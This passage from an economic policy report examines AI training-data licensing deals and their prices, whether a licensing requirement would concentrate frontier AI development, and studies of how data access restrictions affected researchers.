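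Reddit's "other revenue", which excludes advertising, rose from $15.2 million in 2023 to $114.7 million in 2024 and $140.0 million in 2025, mostly because of licensing (Reddit, 2026). At the end of 2025, Reddit still had $143.7 million to earn from long contracts, mostly for content. It expected to earn $118.9 million of this in 2026 and only $24.8 million in 2027, which suggests that the first contracts were close to expiring.

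These deals may not be renewed. *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (International Business Times, 2026) describes reports in July 2026 that Reddit would not extend its Google deal. A week later, Reddit published results without announcing any new licences, and its shares fell 21% in a day, according to *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (The Straits Times, 2026). The company said it was still talking to its partners. Its other revenue still rose 35% on a year earlier to $48 million in the third quarter, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026). The 2024 prices were a first attempt at valuing the data, and the next contracts could be very different.

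For images, Shutterstock told investors that its data revenue grew more than fivefold to $104 million in 2023. The company expected $138 million in 2024 and $250 million a year by 2027, according to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock Made $104 Million Licensing Assets to AI Devs Last Year* (2024). Its "anchor customers" pay about $10 million a year each, according to a Bloomberg story republished by EMEA Tribune. Shutterstock's rival Getty Images signed two deals in late 2025, one with a large AI company and one with a social platform, worth about $65 million together, according to MarketBeat's *Getty Images Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*.

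Academic publishers disclose less about their customers. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Perplexity as Wiley's buyers, but Quartz reports that the $23 million came from a single company that Wiley did not name. Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, expected more than $75 million in AI revenue in one year, so Microsoft's initial $10 million was a small part of Informa's AI sales.

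### Price per work

Some of these deals can be converted into a price per item.

| Material | Calculation | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins book | $5,000 ÷ 3 years | $1,667 a year |
| Image from the stock library Freepik | $6 million ÷ 200 million images | 3 cents |
| Reddit post or comment, sold to Google | $60 million ÷ 22 billion items | 0.27 cents a year |
| One year of Reddit's archive, sold to Google | $60 million ÷ 19 years of posts | $3.2 million a year |
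| Unpublished video | $1 to $4 a minute × 60 | $60 to $240 an hour |
| Independent music track | No conversion needed | €0.30 to €2.00 |

The Reddit calculations are averages over the whole site, based on the more than two billion posts and 20 billion comments Reddit reported in its *Form 10-K* as of the end of 2024. Google also gets new posts as they appear. The same calculation isn't possible for the news and academic deals because their published terms don't include the number of articles or years of archive covered.

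Books cost far more per word than Reddit content. If a book has 80,000 words and the average Reddit post or comment has 40, HarperCollins charges about 2 cents per word per year, roughly 300 times Reddit's rate of less than a hundredth of a cent. A book is edited and hard to replace with another source, while one comment among billions adds very little to a model.

A research group would probably find the minimum purchase a bigger obstacle than the unit price. At Google's average rate, ten million Reddit comments would cost about $27,000 a year, which a research grant could cover. But the deals with known prices cover the whole site and cost tens of millions of dollars. Books are expensive even in small numbers. At HarperCollins's price, licensing a thousand titles would cost $5 million, and licensing all of the nearly 200,000 books in the pirated Books3 collection would cost about $1 billion.

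Today's prices are also a poor guide to what developers would pay under a licensing law. Developers who rely on fair use for public web pages pay mainly for material they cannot easily crawl. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that most reported deals appear to be for private or restricted material. Google said its Reddit deal did not change how it used content that anyone could crawl, according to mythos.one's *Reddit's Data Licensing Deals*. Google therefore paid the $60 million partly for complete and convenient delivery. If the law required permission for every page, owners could charge for material that developers now take without paying. But prices could be lower than today's, because many more owners would be selling, and a statutory or collective licence could set a standard rate well below what large publishers negotiate.

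### Is the Anthropic settlement a price for books?

Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion to settle claims over the pirated books in its library. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put this at about $3,000 per book, which implies it covers about 500,000 books. The per-book amount is fairly close to HarperCollins's $5,000, but because it settles piracy claims, the two figures together don't establish a market price for using a book in AI training.

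Microsoft pays HarperCollins for permission to use a book for three years, whereas Anthropic paid to settle a lawsuit over how it had obtained its copies. The judge had already ruled that the training itself was fair use. Anthropic also has to delete the pirated files.

The size of the settlement reflects what Anthropic might have lost in court. Statutory damages range from $750 to $150,000 per work, or $375 million to $75 billion for 500,000 books. Anthropic paid four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. The range is the same for every book, regardless of how useful it is for training.

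The same method would give different prices for different defendants. Authors could expect much less from suing a university that had copied lawfully bought books, because of the waiver for good-faith copying by university staff. An independent safety institute without that protection might face the full range of damages, even if it used the books in the same way. A licence fee would not normally vary like this.

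Where courts allow developers to scan books they have bought, as the judge in this case did, a developer can skip the licence and pay only for a second-hand copy and the cost of scanning it. A publisher that wants $5,000 has to offer something more, such as clean files, legal certainty or permission in countries where scanning would be illegal.

### Who buys and who sells

A few large technology companies buy most of the data in the public deals. Media and the Machine counted 91 deals, of which OpenAI accounts for 24, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta. The UK government found about 14 major deals in 2024 in which the content provider's parent company was British, and the buyers were four American companies.

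The sellers are more varied. News publishers made 48 of the 91 deals, music and audio companies 16, and image and video companies 12. The most frequent sellers were Shutterstock with seven deals, Wikimedia with six and Reddit with five. Wikipedia's text is free to reuse, so Wikimedia's customers are presumably paying for fast and reliable delivery.

Most of the money goes to whoever controls a collection, who may not have created its contents. Only 7 of the 24 deals listed by Oderinwale and Kazlauskas pay the original creators. HarperCollins splits its fee equally with the author, and *Le Monde* gives its journalists a quarter of its AI licensing revenue, but Reddit's users and the researchers who write for Wiley's journals get nothing.

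Open Data Labs' *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)*, a longer list connected to the same paper, also names the buyers. Its prices need checking, since it puts one company's $450 million annual revenue beside two unrelated deals. None of the buyers it names is a university or an independent research nonprofit, although several entries omit the buyer. The university presses of Oxford and Johns Hopkins appear as sellers, having licensed their books to AI companies. In the shorter list, the only entry for people who build open models is the free data from LAION and Common Crawl.

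A lack of public reports is weak evidence that universities never buy training data. A university that paid a publisher a few thousand dollars for a text collection would have little reason to announce it, and newspapers would be unlikely to report it.

Small companies sometimes buy training data. Reka, a start-up that makes language models, licensed images and video from Shutterstock on undisclosed terms. Constellation Research reports that Shutterstock's chief executive told investors the company had won its first seven-figure contract involving a venture-backed start-up. Potato, which makes software for reviewing papers and planning laboratory work, licensed content from Wiley. Wiley has said it is open to taking a share of a customer's revenue as payment. This helps a start-up that has a product but little cash, but not a safety group that gives its results away and so has no revenue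 to share.

Besides money, large buyers can offer things that a research group does not have. News Corp received credits for OpenAI's services as well as cash, and OpenAI became one of Reddit's advertising partners. The Straits Times reports that in its current negotiations Reddit wants chatbots to name it as a source and send people to its site, but a university can't send it millions of visitors.

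### From archives to live feeds

In early deals, developers mostly paid for text to train on. Newer deals increasingly cover retrieval, in which an AI system searches a source when a user asks a question and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. The model can then answer questions about this morning's news without any change to its weights.

Media and the Machine counts 12 deals in 2023, 2 of them for live access or attribution, and 28 in 2024, 11 of them for those uses. It counts 18 live-access or attribution deals in 2025 and projects 34 for 2026. Many contracts cover both live access and training. Meta's deal with News Corp, for example, lets Meta retrieve new articles and train on old ones.

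How developers pay is also changing. A flat fee suits a training archive, since the developer may need to copy it only once. When a system retrieves articles to answer questions, the publisher can charge for each use. Quartz reports that Reddit has discussed a contract under which it would earn more as its posts became more valuable to AI answers. ProRata, a search start-up, already gives publishers half the revenue from its Gist.AI product.

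Most of this matters little to researchers who train models. An experiment on how a harmful behaviour develops needs a fixed set of documents that another group can reuse, which a feed that changes every hour can't provide. Retrieved articles also never become part of the model's weights, so researchers can't use them to study what it learned in training. Under Wiley's arrangement with Anthropic, for example, people who subscribe to both companies can ask Claude about Wiley's articles, but a subscriber who wanted to train a model on those articles would still need another licence or an exception.

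Researchers who study AI search are more directly affected. For example, they may need the same live sources as the companies to test whether a hidden instruction in a web page can take control of an assistant. Everyone who collects web pages is also affected indirectly, because a publisher that earns money from each retrieval has more reason to keep out anyone who does not pay. Reddit plans to test showing its pages only to logged-in users, partly to stop AI companies from scraping them (Vargas, 2026, *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*).

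### Paying for each page, and buying through a marketplace

Under pay-per-crawl schemes, a website's server responds to each page request from a crawler with a price, and sends the page only if the crawler's operator agrees to pay. The UK government cites Cloudflare as an example. Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites, and has begun to block AI crawlers from creators' sites by default unless the AI companies pay.

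Paying per page suits small buyers in principle, because a research group could buy only the pages it needed without negotiating a contract or meeting a minimum purchase. At an illustrative price of one cent per page, a million pages would cost $10,000.

Other groups that wanted to repeat the work would each have to fetch and pay for their own copies, unless the fee included the right to share the pages. Without that right, ten groups would spend a total of $100,000 on the same million pages. The fee also might not cover training, since paying to receive a page does not automatically permit every later use of it.

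These schemes could also weaken the research exceptions in the UK and the EU, which depend on lawful access. If a website charges for access, a researcher may have to pay before the exception applies.

Marketplaces are meant to reduce the cost of dealing with many owners. An intermediary gathers works from many sellers, checks who owns the rights and offers buyers a single contract. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas explain why such markets are slow to develop. A buyer cannot judge a dataset without examining it, but anyone who can examine it can also copy it. Examining it also doesn't show whether the seller owns the rights. Buyers therefore rely on intermediaries they trust, who add their own charges.

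Existing marketplaces differ in what they sell. ProRata uses publishers' articles to answer questions in its own search product, so it is not a source of training text. More than a million people have contributed personal data to Vana's shared pools, usually for a few dollars each. These pools might interest researchers who study how models handle private information, but they would still have to check what the contributors had consented to.

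It is unclear whether any of these services offer special terms for research. The UK government's account of Cloudflare's scheme and Quartz's account of ProRata and Vana mention no research discount or exemption. To offer a discount, a seller would have to decide who counts as a researcher. A university could prove its status fairly easily, but an unaffiliated individual would find it harder, and a nonprofit that shares its findings with an AI company might have to show that it was not buying data for the company.

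## Would a licensing requirement concentrate frontier development?

A licensing requirement would make frontier models more expensive to build. At licensing prices close to today's, it would probably exclude few companies that can already afford the computing. The added cost would be a much greater burden for smaller developers. Nobody has measured the effect of such a rule on AI development, so these conclusions rest on reported licensing prices and estimates of what developers spend.

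Some of the warnings about concentration come from companies that could easily afford to pay for licences. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub told the U.S. Copyright Office that a consent requirement would leave AI to "a small set of companies" able to run large licensing programmes, or to developers in countries that require no licence (*Copyright Licensing and Human Advancement*, The Scholarly Kitchen, 2024). Their statement is weak evidence either way, because Microsoft would belong to that small set but would also save a great deal in fees if the law required no licence.

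### How licensing could favour large firms

If a publisher charges every buyer the same price for its archive, the fee takes a much larger share of a small developer's budget than of a large one's. Transaction costs have a similar effect because they grow with the number of rights holders, not the size of the buyer. A contract with one publisher takes about as much legal work for a start-up as for Google, and both must repeat that work for each additional publisher.

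A simple formula shows how the two costs combine:

Licensing share of total cost = (F + n × t) ÷ (C + F + n × t)

Licensing costs consist of the fees themselves and the transaction costs of dealing with each rights holder. If both are the same for every developer, they take up a smaller share of total spending for developers that spend more on everything else, mainly computing and staff. This favours the biggest spenders. If each fee is instead a fixed percentage of the buyer's spending, fees weigh equally on all developers and only the transaction costs favour large ones. How sellers or the law set fees therefore matters as much as how high the fees are.

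The number of rights holders a developer must negotiate with can also matter a great deal. A developer can license 200,000 books in one negotiation if a single body represents all their authors. If it has to find each author and agree terms separately, even at $100 per book, it spends $20 million before paying any licensing fees.

Exclusive deals could keep some data from rivals at any price. Peukert argues in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that a single multi-year contract could give one buyer exclusive access to decades of news or scientific literature. Volume discounts or early access for one buyer can have much the same effect without formal exclusivity. So far, however, large sellers such as News Corp and Reddit have preferred to license to several customers. An owner can license the same text many times, so a buyer that wants exclusive rights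 has to pay enough to make up for the lost sales to others.

Some developers already control large supplies of text. Meta has trained models partly on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Abbott and Marar point out in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* that others can scrape those posts too. Under a licensing requirement, other developers would need permission, while Meta might already have the rights it needs through its terms with users. Google is in a similar position with YouTube, which it owns. According to the UK government, YouTube has changed its terms to restrict AI training by outsiders.

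Companies that trained models before the rule took effect would also have a head start. They paid little for most of their text, and their models could earn revenue and generate synthetic data for the next ones. A new entrant would have to pay from the beginning. This lead could shrink, though. A country could apply its rule to every model on its market, including models trained elsewhere, as one of the UK's options would have done. Developers may also have to pay for past copying, as Anthropic did over its pirated books. And old data loses value, although how fast depends on its use. Peukert and colleagues found in a large field experiment that personalised news recommendations stopped improving click rates after a day and a half without fresh data on users' clicks, whereas a language model's knowledge of grammar or chemistry lasts much longer.

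### A $710 million example

Suppose a developer wants to license news from a large publisher for $50 million a year, posts from a large forum for $60 million a year, and 200,000 books at $3,000 each. These prices are based on the News Corp and Reddit deals and the Anthropic settlement. The books cost $600 million, so the first year's bill is $710 million. No developer has announced buying such a bundle, the example leaves out most of the web, and the book price comes from a piracy settlement instead of a sale.

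How much $710 million matters to a frontier developer depends on its budget, and the available budget estimates measure different things. *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, which includes both training models and running them for customers. For 2024, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development. Only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released, and the rest went to other work, such as experiments and generating synthetic data.

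The table compares the bundle with these budgets and with two hypothetical smaller ones. It leaves out transaction costs.

| Developer and budget before licences | Bundle compared with budget | Licences as a share of total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, computing and infrastructure, 2026 rate: $40 billion | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| OpenAI, research computing, 2024: $5 billion | 14% | 12% |
| OpenAI, final training runs only, 2024: $500 million | 1.4 times | 59% |
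| Start-up: $100 million | 7 times | 88% |
| University project: $1 million | 710 times | 99.9% |

Whether the bundle is expensive for a frontier developer depends on the comparison. It costs more than OpenAI's final training runs in 2024, but reaching the frontier takes more than paying for a final run. Total spending on research computing is a better comparison, and it has probably grown a great deal since 2024. Anthropic spent only $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023.

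The start-up could not afford even the news and forum licences, which together cost $110 million a year. The university's entire $1 million would pay for about a week of the news licence, or for 333 books. If the book licence lasted three years, as HarperCollins's does, and its cost were spread over that term, the bundle would still average $310 million a year, three times the start-up's budget.

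Transaction costs would matter to the university even if the sellers charged it nothing. If three contracts each took $100,000 of legal and technical work, they would use up nearly a third of its budget. Anthropic spends that much on computing in about four minutes.

### Why estimates of data costs differ so much

The bundle covers only a small part of what a frontier model learns from. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write all of a model's training text from scratch, and compares that with the cost of training the model. It covers 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024.

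They deliberately chose assumptions that kept the estimated cost of writing low. They assumed that writers produce 30 words a minute without stopping to think, research or edit, and they note that their own paper would have taken about two hours at that speed. The writers earn $3.85 an hour, the median legal minimum wage across 167 countries. On these assumptions, a 70,000-word novel costs $150 and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* costs $85,560, although its publisher spent about $32 million on the fifteenth edition. They took training costs from earlier estimates based on hardware, energy and, for some models, staff salaries.

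Even so, for every model, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. Kandpal and Raffel summarise the gap as 10 to 1,000 times. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4. It was about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was unusually cheap to train, which puts it above their range. They also compared the cost of the text with the annual revenue of ten organisations that train large models. It exceeded 10% of revenue for eight of them and total revenue for three. They conclude that if developers had to pay even these wages, only the wealthiest could still train the best models.

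A figure in the UK government's March 2026 impact assessment seems to contradict this. The assessment compares the £2.2 billion worldwide revenue of companies selling AI training datasets with the £197 billion invested in AI in 2024, and concludes that data accounts for around 1% of that investment.

The two figures measure different things. The UK's 1% figure compares what buyers paid for data with all investment in AI, which covers much more than training models. It leaves out most of the text developers used, because they took it from the web without paying. Kandpal and Raffel put a value on that unpaid text and compare it only with the cost of training. The UK figure therefore gives little idea of what data would cost under a licensing requirement. The government warns that developers might pass on higher costs to users if they had to license everything.

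Kandpal and Raffel estimate what developers owe the people who wrote the text, which is not a forecast of licence fees either. A market price could be much lower, because the text already exists and its owners can sell it to many developers. They count the full cost of writing the text for every model, even when several models were trained on the same web pages. If ten developers split that cost equally, each would pay a tenth of it.

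Sag puts Meta's Llama 3 training data at 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words if a token averages three-quarters of a word. The table shows the uncertainty by applying three different prices per word to a dataset of this size, assuming 40 words in a forum post and 80,000 in a book.

| Basis for the price | Price per word | Cost of 11 trillion words |
|---|---|---|
| Google's reported deal with Reddit | 0.007 cents a year | About $750 million a year |
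| Kandpal and Raffel's wage | 0.21 cents | About $24 billion |
| $3,000 per book | 3.75 cents | More than $400 billion |

The last row is an upper limit that no developer would reach, because nobody would pay the price of a book for every comment and product page on the web. A realistic mixture would be mostly cheap text, with a little expensive text. If most of it cost about as much as Reddit's posts, a frontier developer could afford the fees. If the average came close to Kandpal and Raffel's wage figure, the text would cost more than half of what Anthropic spends each year on computing and infrastructure.

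### Is data a barrier to entry?

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a barrier to entry. Abbott and Marar, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, use a strict test under which a cost is a barrier only if it delays or hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than the proposed remedy would. An expensive input does not meet this test if new companies can raise money to buy it, and AI start-ups have raised plenty. By March 2024, for instance, Cohere had raised $435 million and Mistral AI $553 million.

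They also argue that owning data has not determined which companies succeed. By November 2024, 17 laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4. In December 2025, ChatGPT had 61% of the chatbot market and Google's Gemini had about 15%, even though Google had far more data from its users.

This is good evidence about competition so far, but weaker evidence about competition under a licensing requirement, because the new companies did not have to pay for most of their text. Abbott and Marar themselves write that most of the popular models that have entered the market were trained entirely on public web data. They cite free collections such as Common Crawl and the Pile as reasons entry is cheap. A licensing requirement could put a price on those collections or make them unavailable.

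Their account of EU privacy law supports the concern that licensing would concentrate development. They argue that the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, hurt small firms most because compliance has high fixed costs. They say fewer new firms and applications appeared, venture capital investment fell, and the largest companies gained market share. Unlike licensing, privacy law sets no price for data, but Peukert argues that licensing would also put small developers at a disadvantage because they lack the specialised teams and capital needed to negotiate, audit and integrate large content agreements. He expects consolidation on both sides of the market, with fewer large publishers selling to fewer large AI companies.

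Abbott and Marar could reply that entrants would raise money for licences, as they already do for chips. That works for a start-up with a promising product, but not for a university or a nonprofit, which cannot offer investors a share of its profits. Abbott and Marar also expect developers to need less text in future, because synthetic data is improving and many new models are specialised. They cite studies in which models trained on small, well-chosen datasets did better than larger models.

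Peukert discloses research funding from public bodies such as the Swiss National Science Foundation, and support in money or data from companies including Google and GitHub. He also belongs to VG WORT and GEMA, German bodies that collect copyright fees for writers and composers. His preferred remedy, a statutory or collective licence open to all developers, could benefit both collecting bodies, which would handle the payments, and AI companies, which would gain legal certainty.

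### Could small developers pay less?

Rights holders reply that sellers can charge small buyers less. The Copyright Alliance (2025), which represents more than two million creators and 15,000 organisations, told the US government that licences are a normal cost of business, like chips and cloud computing. The group adds in *Generative AI Licensing Isn’t Just Possible, It’s Essential* that terms vary with the buyer and that nobody would expect a start-up to pay as much as a technology giant.

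The group also accuses large AI companies of hypocrisy when they speak up for start-ups, and points out that the industry became concentrated without a licensing requirement. It cites Character.AI, a start-up that gave up developing its own large language model and made a deal with Google. Amazon made similar deals with the start-ups Adept and Covariant. These cases show that licensing is not the main cause of concentration, though it could still have an effect.

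Sellers do have a reason to offer small buyers discounts, because supplying one more customer costs a publisher very little. The publisher gains from any fee a small buyer can afford, as long as large buyers keep paying full price. Wiley's openness to revenue sharing suggests that some sellers will adapt their terms, but few small buyers have published what they paid, so it is hard to tell how large any discounts are.

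A discount is also risky for the publisher if the buyer can pass the text on. A start-up that keeps its training data private is a fairly safe customer, but if a research group publishes its dataset, other developers could take the text without paying the publisher. Discounts are therefore least likely for fully open models, whose developers release the training data so that anyone can check how the models were built.

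Small developers also face legal risk under the present rules. More than 50 copyright lawsuits over AI were under way in US federal courts by October 2025, according to the Copyright Alliance. A company like Anthropic can survive a $1.5 billion settlement, but a much smaller claim could put a start-up out of business. A cheap, simple licence that removed this risk might therefore help small developers more than leaving the law uncertain, provided it covered enough of the text they need.

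### Could anyone license enough text?

Peukert worries that only a few developers could afford licences. Sag doubts that even the largest companies could license text on the scale they use now. Developers can make deals with the owners of large collections, but they gain so little from any single book or post that negotiating for it separately is not worthwhile. Sag and a co-author calculated that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to produce as much text as Llama 3 was trained on, and that text would still lack the variety a general model needs. There are not enough other large owners to supply the rest, and some of the biggest already belong to the major technology companies.

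A collecting body could in theory represent everyone else, as ASCAP does for American songwriters. ASCAP divides its income using data on which songs people play, and to save on administration it pays out only amounts of at least $1 by bank transfer or $100 by cheque. Sag argues that a similar body for language models could not work out which texts had influenced a model's answers. It would have to split its income equally among everyone who had ever posted online, and most shares would be too small to pay out. It could still collect money from developers, but Sag thinks it would work more like a tax than a licence.

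If Sag is right, a strict opt-in rule would prevent every developer, including the richest firms, from lawfully training models as they do now. Developers would have to use much less text or train in a country without the rule. Companies with large platforms of their own would have an advantage, but even they would lose most of the web as training data.

The Copyright Alliance concedes that licensing every work scraped from the internet may not be practical, and says copyright owners want developers to license large, well-organised collections instead. If the law allows developers to use the rest of the web without permission, the additional cost may be close to the $710 million example. If the law forbids this, developers may have no practical way to license the rest, even if large owners are willing to sell.

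### What licensing would add to the cost of computing

The cost of computing already limits frontier development to a few companies. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI divided the cost of developing frontier models into hardware (47% to 67%), staff (29% to 49%) and energy (2% to 6%). It did not list data separately. It warned that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued, too much for all but the best-funded organisations. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 to estimate that the most expensive single run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's.

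A company would need about $40 billion a year to match Anthropic's spending. The illustrative bundle would increase this to $40.7 billion. Probably few companies could raise the first amount but not the second, so a licensing requirement at this price would hardly change the number of firms at the frontier. At Kandpal and Raffel's wage, the company would need another $24 billion, which could well decide whether investors would support it.

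A company can also compete by following the leaders at much lower cost. Epoch AI observes that if a developer spends most of its money on exploration, a competitor who learns what worked can copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. Abbott and Marar cite DeepSeek, which matched leading models at a much lower training cost through clever engineering.

Licence fees would hurt such followers more than leaders. A follower can skip most of the failed experiments but still needs a comparable amount of text, so in the formula C falls while F stays the same. DeepSeek-V3 has such an extreme ratio in Kandpal and Raffel's results because its training was cheap, but its text would have cost as much to write as anyone else's. A developer that spent $500 million to catch up would more than double its costs by buying the $710 million bundle. Licensing could therefore leave the leading companies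 in place and make it harder for cheaper rivals to compete with them.

The effect also depends on where the rule applies. If one country requires licences and others do not, companies that can train abroad avoid the cost and gain an advantage over those that cannot. The UK government expects small firms to find it hardest to move their training.

### Developers below the frontier

The UK government's impact assessment is the most detailed official prediction of how licensing would affect smaller developers. One option it covered would require licences for all training on copyright works. Models made abroad would have to meet the same rule before they could be offered in the UK. The government expected the best-funded firms to absorb the costs and start-ups to fall behind. A developer might have to negotiate with many rights holders and check datasets obtained from others, which the government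 thought could be too expensive for a small company. About 94% of the UK's AI companies are micro, small or medium-sized.

Many of these companies adapt a large model that someone else has built, often with a little extra training for a particular task, instead of training their own. They would face a different risk, which is that the original developer might raise its prices to cover licences or withdraw the model from the country. The government notes that Meta cancelled the release of a Llama model in the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation, but adds that the EU's transparency rules have not caused leading developers to leave.

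The government acknowledges that it has little evidence, and it did not put a monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option. It knows of no frontier training in UK data centres, and UK companies' share of notable AI models fell from around 11% in 2010–14 to 3% in 2020–24 and to none in 2025. Copyright law may have contributed, but so may the price of electricity and the supply of computing power. The UK's text and data mining exception for research has been in force since 2014, so a change in the law cannot explain the later part of the decline. At most, the existing law became a bigger obstacle as models needed more text.

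Industry surveys are also inconclusive. ACT, a trade body for small technology companies, found that nearly 60% of developers in the EU and the UK reported delays to product launches, but the government could not tell whether copyright had caused any of them. It also cites research linking broader copyright exceptions to more AI patents and more new AI organisations. That research is more relevant to who can enter the market, although countries with broad exceptions may differ in many other ways.

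University and nonprofit laboratories have fewer resources than these companies and would not build a frontier model in any case, but licensing affects whether they can train a model of any useful size. They would not need the whole $710 million bundle. A training set of 10 billion tokens, tiny compared with Llama 3's, would cost about $500,000 a year at Reddit's average price, if Reddit would sell so little. Anthropic spends that much on computing in less than seven minutes, but it is half of the university project's $1 million.

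Small laboratories could avoid the fees where a research exception covers their work. They could also start from an open-weight model that a richer company has trained, but then they would depend on that company's choice of training data and its willingness to release the weights.

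## What happened to researchers when other data was put behind permission or payment?

When data becomes expensive or hard to get permission for, newcomers and researchers at poorer institutions are the most likely to go without it. Nobody has measured what a training licence does to AI researchers, so the evidence comes from studies of satellite images, wartime science books, laboratory mice and social media posts. The most careful studies show who started work when access became easier. It is reasonable, though unproven, to infer that the same people would drop out if access became harder.

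### Countries where researchers need consent

The study closest to AI training is *Is Europe Falling Behind in Data Mining?* (Handke, Guibault and Vallbé, 2015), which counted academic articles about data mining from 42 large economies up to 2014. It found 18,441 among nearly 24 million articles of all kinds. It also classified each country by whether a researcher with lawful access to a work needed the owner's consent to mine it. Most EU countries required consent at the time, while fair use probably made it unnecessary in the United States.

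Data mining accounted for 0.54 of every thousand articles in countries that required consent, and 1.64 in countries where researchers probably did not need it. With controls for income, population, the rule of law and total research output, the gap was about 1.5 articles per thousand. Among countries that required consent, those with a stronger rule of law published less data mining research, as one would expect if researchers there were more likely to obey a restrictive law.

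The comparison has weaknesses. The permissive group provides only 71 of the 767 yearly observations and includes countries with strong computer science, such as the United States and Taiwan. Several other countries, including Canada and South Korea, joined the group late in the period, when data mining was growing almost everywhere, and the 2015 results do not control separately for the year. Japan and the UK, which had passed explicit exceptions for mining, averaged only 0.60 per thousand afterwards, though this rests on six observations from soon after the change. The final version, *Copyright's impact on data mining in academic research* (2021), uses designs it calls quasi-experimental and reaches the same conclusion. Its data still end before the EU adopted its research exception in 2019, so it does not show whether that exception helped.

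### Who comes in when access gets easier

Three other studies each follow one change in access and compare the material it affected with similar material it affected less or not at all.

Landsat is a NASA programme that has taken satellite images of the Earth since 1972. In 1985 the US government handed it to a private operator, which charged $4,400 an image and forbade buyers to share. In 1995 the government took it back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) compares places with many good images to places where cloud or technical faults had left few, because the 1995 change should matter most where there were many.

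In 1942, the US government seized German-owned copyrights and licensed American publishers to reprint German science books. The owners could not refuse, and prices fell by 25% on average. The book study, *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2018), compared citations to these books by authors writing in English, most of whom lived in the United States, with citations by authors writing in other languages. It made the same comparison for Swiss books, which the programme left out because Switzerland was neutral.

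DuPont controlled the patents on two types of genetically engineered mice, Cre-lox and Onco. The company demanded royalties on later discoveries, even from academics. In 1998 and 1999 it agreed with the US National Institutes of Health to give non-profit researchers a simple, free licence. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier, distributed the mice. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) tracked citations to the papers that introduced 130 of these mice, and to about 2,000 papers on mice whose terms had not changed.

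| Study | Comparison | Effect of easier access |
|---|---|---|
| Nagaraj and colleagues | Places with many good satellite images against places with few | Papers per place tripled, and highly cited papers rose sixfold |
| Biasi and Moser | English-language against other citations, for German and Swiss books | 67% more English-language citations |
| Murray and colleagues | Mice under the new agreements against other mice | 30% more citations a year: 22% more in the first three years, 43% more later |

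Newcomers account for much of the growth. Under the private operator, the images for a typical Landsat study of three places at two dates cost $26,400. After 1995 they cost $15,000, or less if a colleague already had some of them. Most of the growth in Landsat papers came from outside the world's top 50 universities and from lower-income countries. Authors who had not used Landsat before 1995 introduced 3,982 new study locations, about twice as many as established users did. In the mouse research, citations by senior authors who had never cited a particular mouse rose by 38%. Citations by those who had cited it before rose by 13%, which could be due to chance. Biasi and Moser found that lower prices helped the books reach libraries at less affluent institutions.

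New researchers also brought new topics. After the mouse agreements, the number of keywords new to research on a given mouse rose by 26%, while the use of familiar keywords did not grow. If restrictions have the opposite effect, much of the loss is invisible because it consists of questions researchers never ask.

A licensing rule could make data hard to obtain or legally risky to use, and the mouse study also helps separate these two obstacles. Before the agreements, Cre-lox mice were very hard to obtain. Scientists could get Onco mice informally, but anyone who used them for applied work risked a claim from DuPont. After the agreements eased the terms, citations to Cre-lox mice in basic research journals more than doubled, while applied citations did not change. For Onco mice, applied citations rose by 57% and basic ones did not change significantly. Text on the open web is more like the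 Onco mice. Anyone can download it, but uncertainty about the right to use it may discourage researchers from releasing a model or a dataset.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Citations only approximate research, and access terms changed for few mice. Aghion's (2016) lecture slides on the mouse study, *Économie de la science*, report a check that allows the two groups of mice to follow different trends. The immediate increase then drops to about 15% and is only weakly significant, although it grows in later years. Nagaraj and colleagues cannot separate the effect of Landsat's lower price from that of the right to share, because both changed together. Their evidence on who benefited is also more descriptive than their main result.

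Rights holders could object that if researchers have easy access now, fewer people will produce new material for later researchers to study. In the published version of their paper, Murray and colleagues found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice. But this is only modest reassurance about text, because the scientists who make mice live mostly on salaries and grants, while newspapers and novelists depend on sales.

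### When Twitter and Reddit closed their data

Until 2023, academics could collect about 10 million tweets a month for free through Twitter's application programming interface (API), which lets software request data. In February of that year Twitter, later renamed X, said it would end this access. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) lists the new prices as $100 a month for 10,000 tweets and $5,000 a month for a million. At the second rate, 10 million tweets would cost $50,000 a month.

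Larger packages cost between $42,000 and $210,000 a month, according to Nieman Lab. Researchers could previously buy a live sample of a tenth of all tweets cheaply. The most expensive new package offered a fifth as many tweets for about 400 times the price.

In September 2023 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group that defends researchers' access to technology companies' data, surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers at Reuters' request. Dang reported for Reuters that 30 projects had been cancelled, 47 had stalled and 27 had moved to another platform. Another 47 were continuing, some with little prospect of fresh data. Most respondents named the API changes as the reason for cancelling or pausing.

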